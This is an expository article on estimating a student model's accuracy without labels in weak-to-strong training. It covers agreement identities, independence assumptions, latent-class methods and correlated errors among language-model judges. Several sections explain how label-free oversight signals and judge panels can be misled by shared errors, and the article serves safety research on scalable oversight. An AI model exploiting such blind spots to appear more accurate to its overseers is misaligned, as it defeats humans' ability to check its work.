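# Estimating a student model's accuracy without labels from agreement, consistency and confidence

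## Why a student trained by a weaker supervisor is hard to grade

In weak-to-strong training, a capable machine-learning model (the student) learns a task from the answers of a less capable one (the supervisor). These answers, some of them wrong, serve as the training labels and are called weak labels. AI safety researchers study this arrangement because people may have to train AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge, and the weak supervisor stands in for those people. In that situation, nobody has the correct answers, or ground truth, to grade the student against. A label-free estimator is a rule that tries to grade a model without ground truth, using unlabeled data to produce an accuracy estimate or a score meant to track accuracy.

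Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as judging whether a product review is favourable. The supervisor is right on 70% of inputs, and the student agrees with it on 75%. On the other 25%, exactly one of the two models is right. The student's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 45%, if it is wrong every time they disagree, to 95%, if it is right every time.

| Both models wrong | Student corrects the supervisor | Student makes a new mistake | Student's accuracy |
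|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 25% | 45% |
| 15% | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| 5% | 25% | 0% | 95% |

The example makes the problem easier by assuming that the supervisor's accuracy is known to be 70%. People who supervise a system on work they cannot judge would not know their own accuracy either.

### The experiment of Burns and colleagues

The standard version of the setup comes from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small language models to supervise large ones. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of computation in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. The team used chess puzzles, 22 language benchmarks converted to two-class questions, and the reward-modeling data behind ChatGPT, where a model predicts which of two replies a person preferred.

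On the language benchmarks, they split each dataset in half. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on the first half using ground truth labels. Its predicted class probabilities on the second half became the weak labels, and they fine-tuned a large model on those to get the student. They then fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground truth. That copy's accuracy is the strong ceiling, roughly the best the large model can do at the task.

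Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

PGR is 0 when a student is only as accurate as its supervisor and 1 when it matches the strong ceiling despite learning from weak labels. If the strong ceiling in the opening example is 95%, a student with 75% agreement could have a PGR anywhere from −1 to 1.

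Students almost always beat their supervisors. On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% with an added loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions. On reward modeling, plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10%.

Scores have since risen much higher on some data. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) reported a PGR of 0.23 for two human researchers and 0.97 for a team of AI agents on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents had no ground truth in their workspace, but a remote server that held it returned the PGR of each submission.

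### Ground truth inside and outside the experiment

All three accuracies in the PGR formula require ground truth, and the strong ceiling requires it for both training and scoring. The experiment has ground truth because the benchmarks come with answer keys and the chess puzzles with known best moves. But it models a situation in which people don't have such answers. Burns and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of complicated code, where people cannot tell with any confidence whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

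Burns and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged this gap. They used ground truth for evaluation and checked students against it many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. Their methods, as well as their scores, therefore depend partly on answers that would not exist in the real case. They list estimating a student's error without labels among the open problems.

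Research on training without labels also depends on labels to evaluate its methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested ways of drawing accurate answers from a language model with no labels for the task, or with labels only for an easier task. They scored every method on held-out ground truth, which they point out would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability. For some of the unsupervised methods, they also needed labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true", and chose whichever direction scored better. They also argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are. They built datasets with one of three problems: another feature stood out more than truth, nearly all training examples fell in one class, or some questions had no definite answer. No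 method did reliably well on any of the three. A high score on a task with labels is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will do on a task without them.

EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the OpenAI experiment with openly available models, and its students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. But someone still has to verify that a model generalized as hoped, and the group similarly concluded that this takes a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

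### The agreement identity

For two classes, a short equation relates the two models' agreement rate exactly to their error rates. The supervisor's error rate is e1 and the student's is e2. Shared errors are inputs that both models get wrong, and the joint error rate, e12, is the fraction of all inputs that are shared errors.

Two models that choose between two answers agree in exactly two cases. Either both are wrong, which happens on a fraction e12 of inputs, or both are right. The fraction on which at least one model is wrong is e1 + e2 − e12, where the subtraction corrects for counting the shared errors twice. Both are therefore right on a fraction 1 − e1 − e2 + e12. Adding the two cases gives

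agreement = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2·e12

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive this identity in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* and build an estimator on it. The identity holds only for two classes, because with three or more, both models can be wrong and still disagree.

We can measure the left-hand side by running both models on unlabeled inputs, but we can't observe any of the three error terms on the right. In the opening example, where e1 is 30% and agreement is 75%, the identity reduces to e2 = 2·e12 − 5%. With agreement fixed at 75%, each additional percentage point of shared errors lowers the student's accuracy by two percentage points.

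Adding models adds both equations and unknowns. Three models give four equations, one from the agreement rate of each pair and one from the agreement rate of all three, but they have seven unknown error rates. Platanios and colleagues show that, in general, N models give N fewer equations than unknowns. An estimator that outputs a single accuracy therefore has to add an assumption.

Even without assumptions, one can rule out some accuracies. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, works out which sets of accuracies are consistent with the answers that several classifiers gave. If two models disagree on 25% of two-class inputs, their error rates must add up to at least 25%, so at least one of them is wrong on 12.5% or more. In one example, GPT-4 and a panel of human graders each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for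 the first, a win for the second or a tie. The number of times each grader gave each verdict was enough to prove that at least one grader was no more than about 46% accurate on at least one kind of verdict, whatever the right answers were. But if two models agree on every input, they could both be always right or always wrong, and their answers alone can't show which. This limit matters for weak-to-strong training because it pushes the student to agree with its supervisor.

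Unlimited unlabeled data would not solve the problem either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for a simplified setting in which models predict numbers and the student is linear. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds with the same inputs, the same predictions from two supervisors and the same students, but different correct answers. In one world, the first supervisor has a mean squared error of 3.25 and its student 4.25, so the training did harm. In the other, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the training helped. The results differ because the student drops a component of the supervisor's predictions that it cannot represent, and that component is correct in the first world and mistaken in the second. Any procedure that uses no correct labels must therefore get the direction of the change wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. Li and Cai also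 show that the missing information is small and that the number of correct labels needed to supply it does not depend on the dimension of the student's internal representation.

### Independent errors and calibration

The estimators that follow rely mainly on two assumptions. One is that the two models' errors are independent, meaning that one model's mistakes are no more or less common where the other is mistaken (e12 = e1·e2). The identity then has two unknowns instead of three, so anyone who knows the supervisor's error rate can solve for the student's.

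In the opening example, this produces an error rate of −12.5%, which is impossible. If errors are independent, a student can agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor on at most 70% of inputs, whatever the student's own accuracy. Agreement of 75% therefore means that the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on at least 5% of all inputs. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy after plain fine-tuning. This is to be expected, since the student learned from the supervisor's mistakes along with its correct answers. Agreement below 70% would be consistent with independent errors but would not establish that they are independent.

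Future students may share more errors with their supervisors than these did. Burns and colleagues note that their large models were not specially trained to imitate small models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes.

A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with probability p are right a fraction p of the time. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model that is 90% confident on half of its inputs and 60% confident on the rest is right 75% of the time. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. On a balanced task with two possible answers, a model that gives each answer 50% on every input is perfectly calibrated but right only half the time.

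Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. That is encouraging, but they had trained their supervisors on ground truth, and checking a student's calibration on a new task requires ground truth for that task.

An estimate can also be correct when the models are not calibrated. By the identity, agreement equals the student's accuracy whenever the student repeats exactly half of the supervisor's errors, as in the middle row of the table above. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) has an example with four inputs, where a checking model gives every answer with certainty but gets only two right. It is very poorly calibrated, but it agrees with the model under test on 50% of the inputs, which is that model's true accuracy. The match depends on which errors the two models share, and without labels we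 can't tell a lucky match from a wrong estimate.

### Three uses of an estimate

How good an estimate has to be depends on its use. Some decisions, such as whether a student is reliable enough to deploy, require an estimate close to the student's true accuracy. An estimator that is always ten points too high is no use for these decisions.

The same estimator would order configurations perfectly. A configuration is one complete choice of supervisor, student, loss, hyperparameters and stopping point, and a researcher who compares training methods mostly wants to know which configuration is best. Rank fidelity is how closely the estimator's order matches the order by true accuracy. A constant bias doesn't affect it, but a bias that varies between configurations can reduce it. Agreement with the supervisor could easily have a varying bias, because a method that stops the student from copying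 the supervisor's mistakes lowers agreement while it raises accuracy. Even an estimator that is always within two points of the truth can misorder configurations whose accuracies differ by one point.

Deciding when to stop training means comparing successive versions of one student. The estimate has to peak at about the same time as true accuracy, but its level hardly matters. Burns and colleagues found that on reward modeling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, true accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point by ground truth raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. They call this "cheating" because it uses the labels that are supposed to be missing. Their legitimate rule, stopping according to accuracy on held-out weak labels, gained only about 5 of those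 15 points. That accuracy measures agreement with the supervisor, so a student that matched the supervisor everywhere would get a perfect score despite having a PGR of zero.

### The families of estimators

The main label-free estimators differ in what they measure and in what they assume:

- Agreement methods solve for the accuracies of several models from how often the models agree, usually on the assumption of independent errors; Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, prove that their version converges on the true values under that kind of assumption.
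- Seed-disagreement methods train the same student several times with different random seeds and read its error rate from how often the runs disagree, on the assumption that the runs taken together are calibrated.
- Line-fitting methods compare how often pairs of models agree on familiar and on new data, fit a line to the results, and assume that accuracy follows the same line.
- Confidence methods count the predictions whose confidence passes a threshold, which somebody has to set beforehand on labeled data.
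- Consistency checks put logically related questions to a model and treat a contradiction as proof that at least one answer is wrong.
- Misfit methods measure the difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, and use it to predict how far the student has improved on the supervisor.

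## Recovering accuracies from agreement rates when errors are independent

Medical statisticians faced this problem decades before machine-learning researchers did. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when the patient's true response is unknown. Its model treats the observers' mistakes as independent. If they are, observers who are usually right will agree with each other more often than with one who is often wrong, so the pattern of agreement contains information about each observer's error rate. Later methods for machine-learning models keep this idea but differ in how they do the calculation and in what they assume to be independent.

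### Solving for three models

The simplest version follows from the agreement identity. Write a12 for the rate at which models 1 and 2 agree. If their errors are independent, the joint error rate is e1·e2, and the identity becomes

a12 = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2·e1·e2

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives an expression that factorises:

2·a12 − 1 = (1 − 2·e1)(1 − 2·e2)

Each factor on the right is a model's margin, which is its accuracy minus its error rate. The margin is 0 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a model that is always right.

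Two models give one equation with two unknown margins, so their agreement rate alone can't determine their accuracies. For example, 64% agreement fits a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and a student that is right 85% of the time. It also fits two models that are each right about 76% of the time, or a supervisor that is right 64% of the time and a student that is always right.

A third model adds one unknown but two equations. Multiplying the two equations that contain model 1 and dividing by the one that does not leaves only model 1's margin:

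(1 − 2·e1)² = (2·a12 − 1)(2·a13 − 1) / (2·a23 − 1)

Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student 85% and a third model 80%. Their margins are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. With independent errors, the supervisor and student agree on 64% of inputs, the supervisor and third model on 62%, and the student and third model on 71%. For the student, the formula gives 0.28 × 0.42 / 0.24 = 0.49. Its square root is 0.7, the margin of a model with 85% accuracy.

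The square root could also be −0.7. If all three models reversed every answer, they would agree exactly as often, so accuracies of 30%, 15% and 20% fit the same data. Platanios and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every model beats chance. Jaffe and colleagues assume only that more than half do, which is enough because a single below-chance model would disagree with each of the others more than half the time.

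A third model that barely beats chance makes the estimate sensitive to small measurement errors, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If the third model were 55% accurate, it would agree with the supervisor on 52% of inputs. Measuring that agreement as 51% would raise the student's estimated accuracy from 85% to 99%, and measuring it as 53% would lower it to 79%.

Platanios and colleagues tried the formula on data from NELL, a system that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and beverages. They used three classifiers that relied on different evidence: the adjectives, the verbs, and the other words and phrases that appear with each noun phrase. They checked the estimates against about 20,000 labeled examples in each of 15 categories. The estimated error rates differed from the true ones by an average of 2.82 percentage points. A difference of that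 size matters more when the true error rates are low, and they were all below 10% in three of the five categories plotted. Some estimates also fell outside the range from 0% to 50%, where the true error rates were known to lie.

The classifiers' errors were far from independent, although NELL's developers had worked hard to make them independent. On average, the joint error rate of two classifiers differed from the product of their error rates by about eight times that product. The estimates were still fairly accurate because errors were rare. If two classifiers are each wrong on 3% of inputs, independence would mean they are both wrong on 0.09%, and an excess of eight times that raises the rate to only 0.81%. When a supervisor is wrong on 30% of inputs, a much smaller relative excess can distort the estimates far more.

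### Independence within each class

Models are often more accurate on one class than the other, and this alone makes their errors coincide more often than independence predicts. Suppose half of all product reviews are favourable, and two models are each right on 90% of the favourable reviews and 60% of the unfavourable ones, with independent errors within each group. Both are wrong on 1% of the favourable reviews and 16% of the unfavourable ones, or 8.5% of all reviews. Each model is wrong on 25% of all reviews, so if their errors were independent across all reviews, both would be wrong on only 6.25%. For three such models, the formula estimates each model's accuracy as 79%, when it is actually 75%.

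Most of the later methods therefore assume that errors are independent within each true class, as Dawid and Skene did. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, calls the three-model solution of Platanios and colleagues incorrect because it relies on an "impossible factorization". That seems too strong, because when errors are independent within each class, the joint error rate still equals e1·e2 if at least one of the two models is equally accurate on both classes. The formula does fail when both models are less accurate on the same class, as in the review example.

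The weaker assumption adds unknowns. Each model now has two accuracies, one for each class, and the share of inputs in each class is also unknown, so three models have seven unknowns. Three models can give eight patterns of answers to a two-class question, and the frequencies of those patterns must add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent measurements, just enough for the seven unknowns. Two models are too few because they have five unknowns and only three measurements.

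Epidemiologists use the Hui–Walter method to estimate the error rates of two diagnostic tests without knowing the true diagnoses. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies it to classifiers. The method uses two populations with different shares of positive cases and assumes that each classifier has the same error rates in both, which gives six measurements for six unknowns. In principle, one could apply it to just a supervisor and a student. But it assumes that their errors are independent within each class, and training the student on the supervisor's weak labels is likely to violate that assumption. Slote and Lee propose checking the assumption with a goodness-of-fit test. With only two models, however, any valid solution fits all six measurements exactly, so the test can't detect a violation.

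### From repeated guessing to matrices

Dawid and Skene estimate the error rates and the true answers together, using expectation-maximization (EM). The procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, commonly the majority vote. It treats the guess as ground truth to estimate each observer's error rates, then uses those rates to weight the observers' votes and make a better guess. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene describe this as "slow but sure". However, *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) reports that although each round improves the fit to the data, EM often stops at a solution that is only better than those close to it. In the paper's simulations, starting from the majority vote sometimes led to a poor solution.

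Parisi and colleagues avoid the repeated guessing. They score the two possible answers as +1 and −1 and calculate the covariance between every pair of models, which measures how far their answers move together beyond what each model's general preference for one answer would produce. If errors are independent within each class, then for models i and j

covariance = (1 − b²)(2·πi − 1)(2·πj − 1)

π is a model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, and b is the difference between the shares of the two classes. This equation has the same form as the three-model equation but corrects for unequal accuracy across classes. In the review example, 2a − 1 is 0.34, which is too high because both models lean towards "favourable". The covariance is 0.25, and its square root is 0.5, the margin of a model with 75% accuracy.

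With many models, each off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix is the product of two numbers, one for each model in the pair. A matrix made entirely of such products has rank one, and its leading eigenvector lists those numbers up to a common scale. Sorting them ranks the models by balanced accuracy but does not give the accuracies themselves, because b is unknown.

Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 models answering 600 questions, with balanced accuracies between 30% and 80%. The best model came first in the estimated ranking at least 80% of the time and was in the top five more than 99% of the time. They point out that even correct labels for all 600 questions would not have identified the best model with certainty. They also ran 33 learning algorithms on 17 real datasets, and the rank-one pattern was nearly exact on some of them. On datasets where many of the algorithms did little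 better than chance, the leading component explained only 51% of the variation on average. On others, with very sparse or high-dimensional inputs, many algorithms made identical errors.

Jaffe and colleagues find the missing scale by also calculating the covariance of every three models. This covariance depends on b in a different way, so they can find b by comparing it with the pairwise covariances, and then calculate each model's accuracy on each class. They prove that the error of these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n unlabeled inputs, so four times as much data halves it. For tasks with more than two classes, they compare each class with all the others. This gives how often a model is right on each class, but not which wrong answers it gives.

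Jaffe and colleagues' proof is stronger than their evidence from real tasks. They tested ten classifiers on each of five real datasets and reported how well a weighted vote performed, but they gave no error figures for the estimated accuracies. Weights based on moderately wrong estimates can still produce the right answer, so a good vote does not show that the estimates are accurate.

Steinhardt and Liang's 2016 paper *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* goes beyond error rates and uses the same kind of assumption to estimate risk, meaning a model's expected loss. Corrada-Emmanuel treats that work as a separate line of research, concerned more with minimizing risk when accuracies are unknown than with grading each model.

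### A student that shares its supervisor's errors

In the three-model example, the supervisor and student would both be wrong on 4.5% of inputs if their errors were independent. Suppose instead that the student has picked up some of the supervisor's mistakes, so that both are wrong on 10% of inputs. All three accuracies stay the same, and the third model's errors remain independent of the other two models' errors. The supervisor and student now agree on 75% of inputs instead of 64%. The table shows what the formula returns at different levels of shared errors, with the true accuracies fixed at 70%, 85% and 80%.

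| Shared errors of supervisor and student | Their agreement | Supervisor's estimated accuracy | Student's estimated accuracy | Third model's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 64% | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| 7% | 69% | 73% | 91% | 76% |
| 10% | 75% | 77% | 97% | 72% |
| 13% | 81% | 80% | 102% | 70% |
| 15% | 85% | 82% | 105% | 69% |

At 10%, the student's estimated accuracy is nearly perfect. When the supervisor and student make the same mistake, the third model is usually right and disagrees with both of them. Agreement rates don't show whether the model that disagrees with the other two is right or wrong, so the estimates are too high for the two related models and too low for the unrelated one.

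Agreement of 75% is above the supervisor's accuracy, as it was in many of the runs by Burns and colleagues, so it is not an extreme case. Here, agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy once shared errors exceed 7.5%.

Shared errors multiply the estimated margins of the supervisor and student by the same factor (about 1.34 at 10%), so the formula still ranks the student above the supervisor. But it places the third model about four points below the supervisor, although the third model is ten points more accurate.

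The estimated ratio of the student's margin to the supervisor's is exactly right even when the two share errors, because it does not depend on how often they agree with each other. It equals (2·a23 − 1) / (2·a13 − 1), where 1 is the supervisor, 2 the student and 3 the third model. In the example it is 0.42 / 0.24 = 1.75. If the supervisor is known to be 70% accurate, multiplying its margin of 0.4 by 1.75 gives the student's true margin of 0.7. I think this is the most useful form of the method for weak-to-strong training, but it requires knowing the supervisor's accuracy and having a third model whose errors are independent of the other two models' errors.

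Such a third model may be hard to find, and another student of the same supervisor would not work. Suppose three students learn from weak labels that are 70% accurate. Each student reproduces the weak label on 90% of inputs, equally often when the label is right and when it is wrong, and the students depart from the labels independently of one another. Each student is then right 66% of the time, but any two of them agree on 82% of inputs, so the formula estimates each student's accuracy at 90%.

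The 90% figure accurately measures how often each student matches the weak labels, rather than how often it is correct. Agreement methods look for a hidden set of answers from which the models deviate independently, and the unlabeled data can't show whether those answers are the true ones or the supervisor's. More data would only bring the estimate closer to 90%. A model from outside the experiment may be a better choice, but researchers have to use tasks with ground truth to measure how many errors it shares with the others.

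Medicine has the same difficulty when there is no perfect reference to compare a diagnostic test against. Torrance's (1994) thesis, *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, is about how dependent errors affect the estimates.

### Methods that allow for dependence

Platanios and colleagues relax the independence assumption by choosing the error rates that are closest to independent among all those that satisfy the agreement equations exactly. For every group of two or more models, they take the squared difference between the group's joint error rate and the product of its models' individual error rates, and they minimize the sum of these squared differences.

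On the NELL data, with four classifiers, this brought the average miss down to 0.49 percentage points and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. The independence formula had used only three classifiers, so the fourth may account for part of the improvement. With only 50 unlabeled examples per category, the average miss was 0.82 points.

In a second, harder task, classifiers had to tell from brain scans which of two story passages a person had been reading. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 10.97 points with four classifiers and 4.36 with eight. A maximum-likelihood method given the same eight classifiers was off by 32 points, probably because its search got stuck at a poor solution. Without labels, it would have been hard to know which method to trust.

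Minimizing dependence does not recover the true accuracies in the three-model example. Accuracies of 97%, 77% and 72% explain the observed agreement with no dependence, so the method would select them instead. The rate at which all three models agree does not help either, because for two-class questions it follows from the three pairwise rates. A larger set of models could rule out full independence, but the method would still select the explanation with the least dependence. That choice is reasonable for classifiers designed to use different evidence, but poor for a student that learned from the supervisor's mistakes.

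Platanios and colleagues later built a Bayesian version, whose estimates also came within a few percent of the true values on two real datasets. They then built a version that adds logical constraints between classes.

Parisi and colleagues model the group that shares errors as a "cartel" whose predictions follow a target other than the truth, while the remaining models make independent errors. The covariance matrix then has rank two instead of one. If the target is unrelated to the truth and the cartel is small enough, the leading eigenvector gives the cartel's members no weight, without anyone having to identify them. In simulations where the cartel made up a third of the models, the best model still ranked first at least 80% of the time.

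A supervisor and its students resemble a cartel whose target is the weak labels, but they fit the favourable case badly. Weak labels are usually right more often than not, so the target is related to the truth and the leading eigenvector mixes the two. Size is also a problem, because each group's weight is the sum of its models' squared margins, measured against the target for the cartel and against the truth for everyone else. Three models that each match an unrelated target 90% of the time contribute 3 × 0.8² = 1.92. Independent models with 80% accuracy contribute 0.36 each, so it takes six to outweigh the three. In an experiment with many students and few outside models, the students would outweigh the outside models.

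Corrada-Emmanuel keeps the assumption of independence but searches for sets of three classifiers that come close to meeting it. The experiments used three standard datasets and trained each classifier on different features and examples. Corrada-Emmanuel discarded trios that produced impossible estimates, then compared the remaining estimates with a surface that must contain the true accuracies whatever the correlations are. Estimates far from this surface suggest that the classifiers' errors are dependent. The best remaining trios sometimes gave estimates within about 1% of the true values, but even small correlations still caused problems. As with the barely informative third model, the estimates are especially fragile when a classifier assigns a label to inputs that truly have it about as often as it assigns that label to inputs in general.

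This search needs many candidates with different sources of information. Weak-to-strong training offers few, since every student gets its labels from the supervisor.

### Impossible estimates as an alarm

One reason Corrada-Emmanuel gives for grading models with the algebraic solution instead of the majority vote is that the algebraic solution can show when something is wrong. The equations may have no solution, or the solution may contain complex numbers or accuracies outside the range from 0% to 100%. The majority vote always produces plausible numbers, even when its assumptions fail badly. An algebraic estimate that contains an unresolved square root also proves that the errors on that test were not exactly independent, because such an estimate is irrational and the true accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of two whole numbers.

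But estimates can pass these checks and still be wrong, as Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges. In the three-model example, the student's estimated accuracy exceeds 100% only when shared errors exceed about 11.8% of inputs, and they cannot exceed 15%, the student's error rate. Between 4.5% and 11.8%, the estimates are wrong but possible. The checks therefore miss much of the range that matters, including the case where a student with 85% accuracy appears to have 97%.

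A fourth model allows a better check. If errors are independent within each class, the covariances must satisfy

c12·c34 = c13·c24 = c14·c23

where c12 is the covariance of models 1 and 2, and so on. A supervisor and student that share errors would usually break these equalities if the other two models were independent. Four students with independent departures from the same weak labels would satisfy them perfectly, and so would four identical copies of one model, which the method would rate as 100% accurate.

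Alarms based on logic alone do not need to assume that errors are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds one from the same kind of consistency check that bounded the accuracy of GPT-4 and the human graders. It goes off when no possible answer key would let every judge meet a required accuracy. If the questions have correct answers, this alarm has no false positives. An earlier paper, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), tested a two-class version on three language models that graded a fourth model's arithmetic. The alarm did not go off when the counts were altered so that all three graders met the requirement.

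However, such an alarm proves very little, and it cannot identify which judge is inaccurate. In the three-model example with 10% shared errors, the supervisor and third model disagree on 38% of inputs, so at least one of them is at most 81% accurate. The same agreement rates are compatible with a student that is always right.

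## Nine language-model judges and other measurements of shared errors

Agreement methods depend on models making mistakes independently, but research on panels of language-model judges shows that real models are far from doing so. Developers use these panels to grade answers, hoping that one model will catch what another misses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

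Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. By that standard, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

If the nine models' errors were independent, multiplying their accuracies would give about 29 pairs that all nine get right. Multiplying their error rates would give less than one pair that all nine get wrong. In fact, all nine were right on 290 pairs and wrong on 51. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli gives a rate of about 0.02% for independent judges.

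To measure the dependence, Kohli recorded each model's result on each pair as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, then calculated the correlation φ between every two models' records. Independent errors would give a φ of 0. The average was 0.391, and the 36 values ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. The definition of correlation connects φ to the joint error rate:

e12 = e1·e2 + φ·√(e1(1 − e1)·e2(1 − e2))

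Two judges that are each wrong on 32.5% of inputs would both be wrong on 10.6% if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.391, the average for pairs of judges in the experiment, raises this to 19%. The correlation (φ) was only 0.34 in the earlier three-model example, where a student and supervisor shared errors on 10% of inputs and the student's estimated accuracy was 12 points too high. The judges' errors were more correlated on average, although nobody had trained one judge on another's answers.

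### How nine judges become two votes

Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of votes, using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Suppose k models have the same error rate, and every two of them have the same error correlation φ. Let σ² be the variance of one model's error record. The sum of the k records then contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of φσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

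variance of the average = (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ)

For n independent models, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The formula describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a vote, which Kohli measured separately. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In simulations where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right on about 94%.

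*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models also can't determine how often a whole group fails together. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 would fail only 2.3%. The size of the excess is uncertain because 17 problems is a small sample.

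Two other explanations for the judges' shared errors seem to account for only a small part of them. One is that some questions are hard for everyone. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of sentences on which people had disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Difficulty of this kind therefore explains little of the original correlation, although human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. The other explanation is that the models agreed on a reasonable answer that most people did not choose. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

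Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the answers left the number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On three other datasets, the number was between 1.99 and 2.48.

Kohli also applied Dawid and Skene's expectation-maximization method, which assumes that judges' errors are independent within each class. It inferred the right answer for 70.7% of the pairs, slightly less often than the simple majority vote. On its best dataset, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

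A much larger panel did no better on the same three language-inference tasks. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. The formula gives average correlations of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, higher than among Kohli's nine. A different panel of 32 had 1.68 effective votes on a toxicity task.

Li and colleagues show that the count depends on how it is defined. The panel matched the full spread of human opinion as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels would. A measure of the variety in the models' deviations from human opinion gave 4.2 to 6.5. The figure near two is the relevant one for estimating accuracy, because it comes from the same correlation that determines the joint error rate.

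### Which models make the same mistakes

On questions with more than two options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which would help reveal their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in the published answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with four-option questions, and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard where most questions have ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random.

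On some questions, nearly every model that errs picks the same wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the paper's questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kim and colleagues used regression to find which pairs of models share the most errors. Two models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. These effects would be expected if developers reuse data, components and training methods. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more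 often than two average models.

The reason for the link with accuracy is less clear, and the regression shows associations rather than causes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, though this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. That gives little support to the explanation that accurate models share errors because they have only the hardest questions left to get wrong. Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that different models develop similar internal representations, which could lead them to make the same mistakes.

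Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

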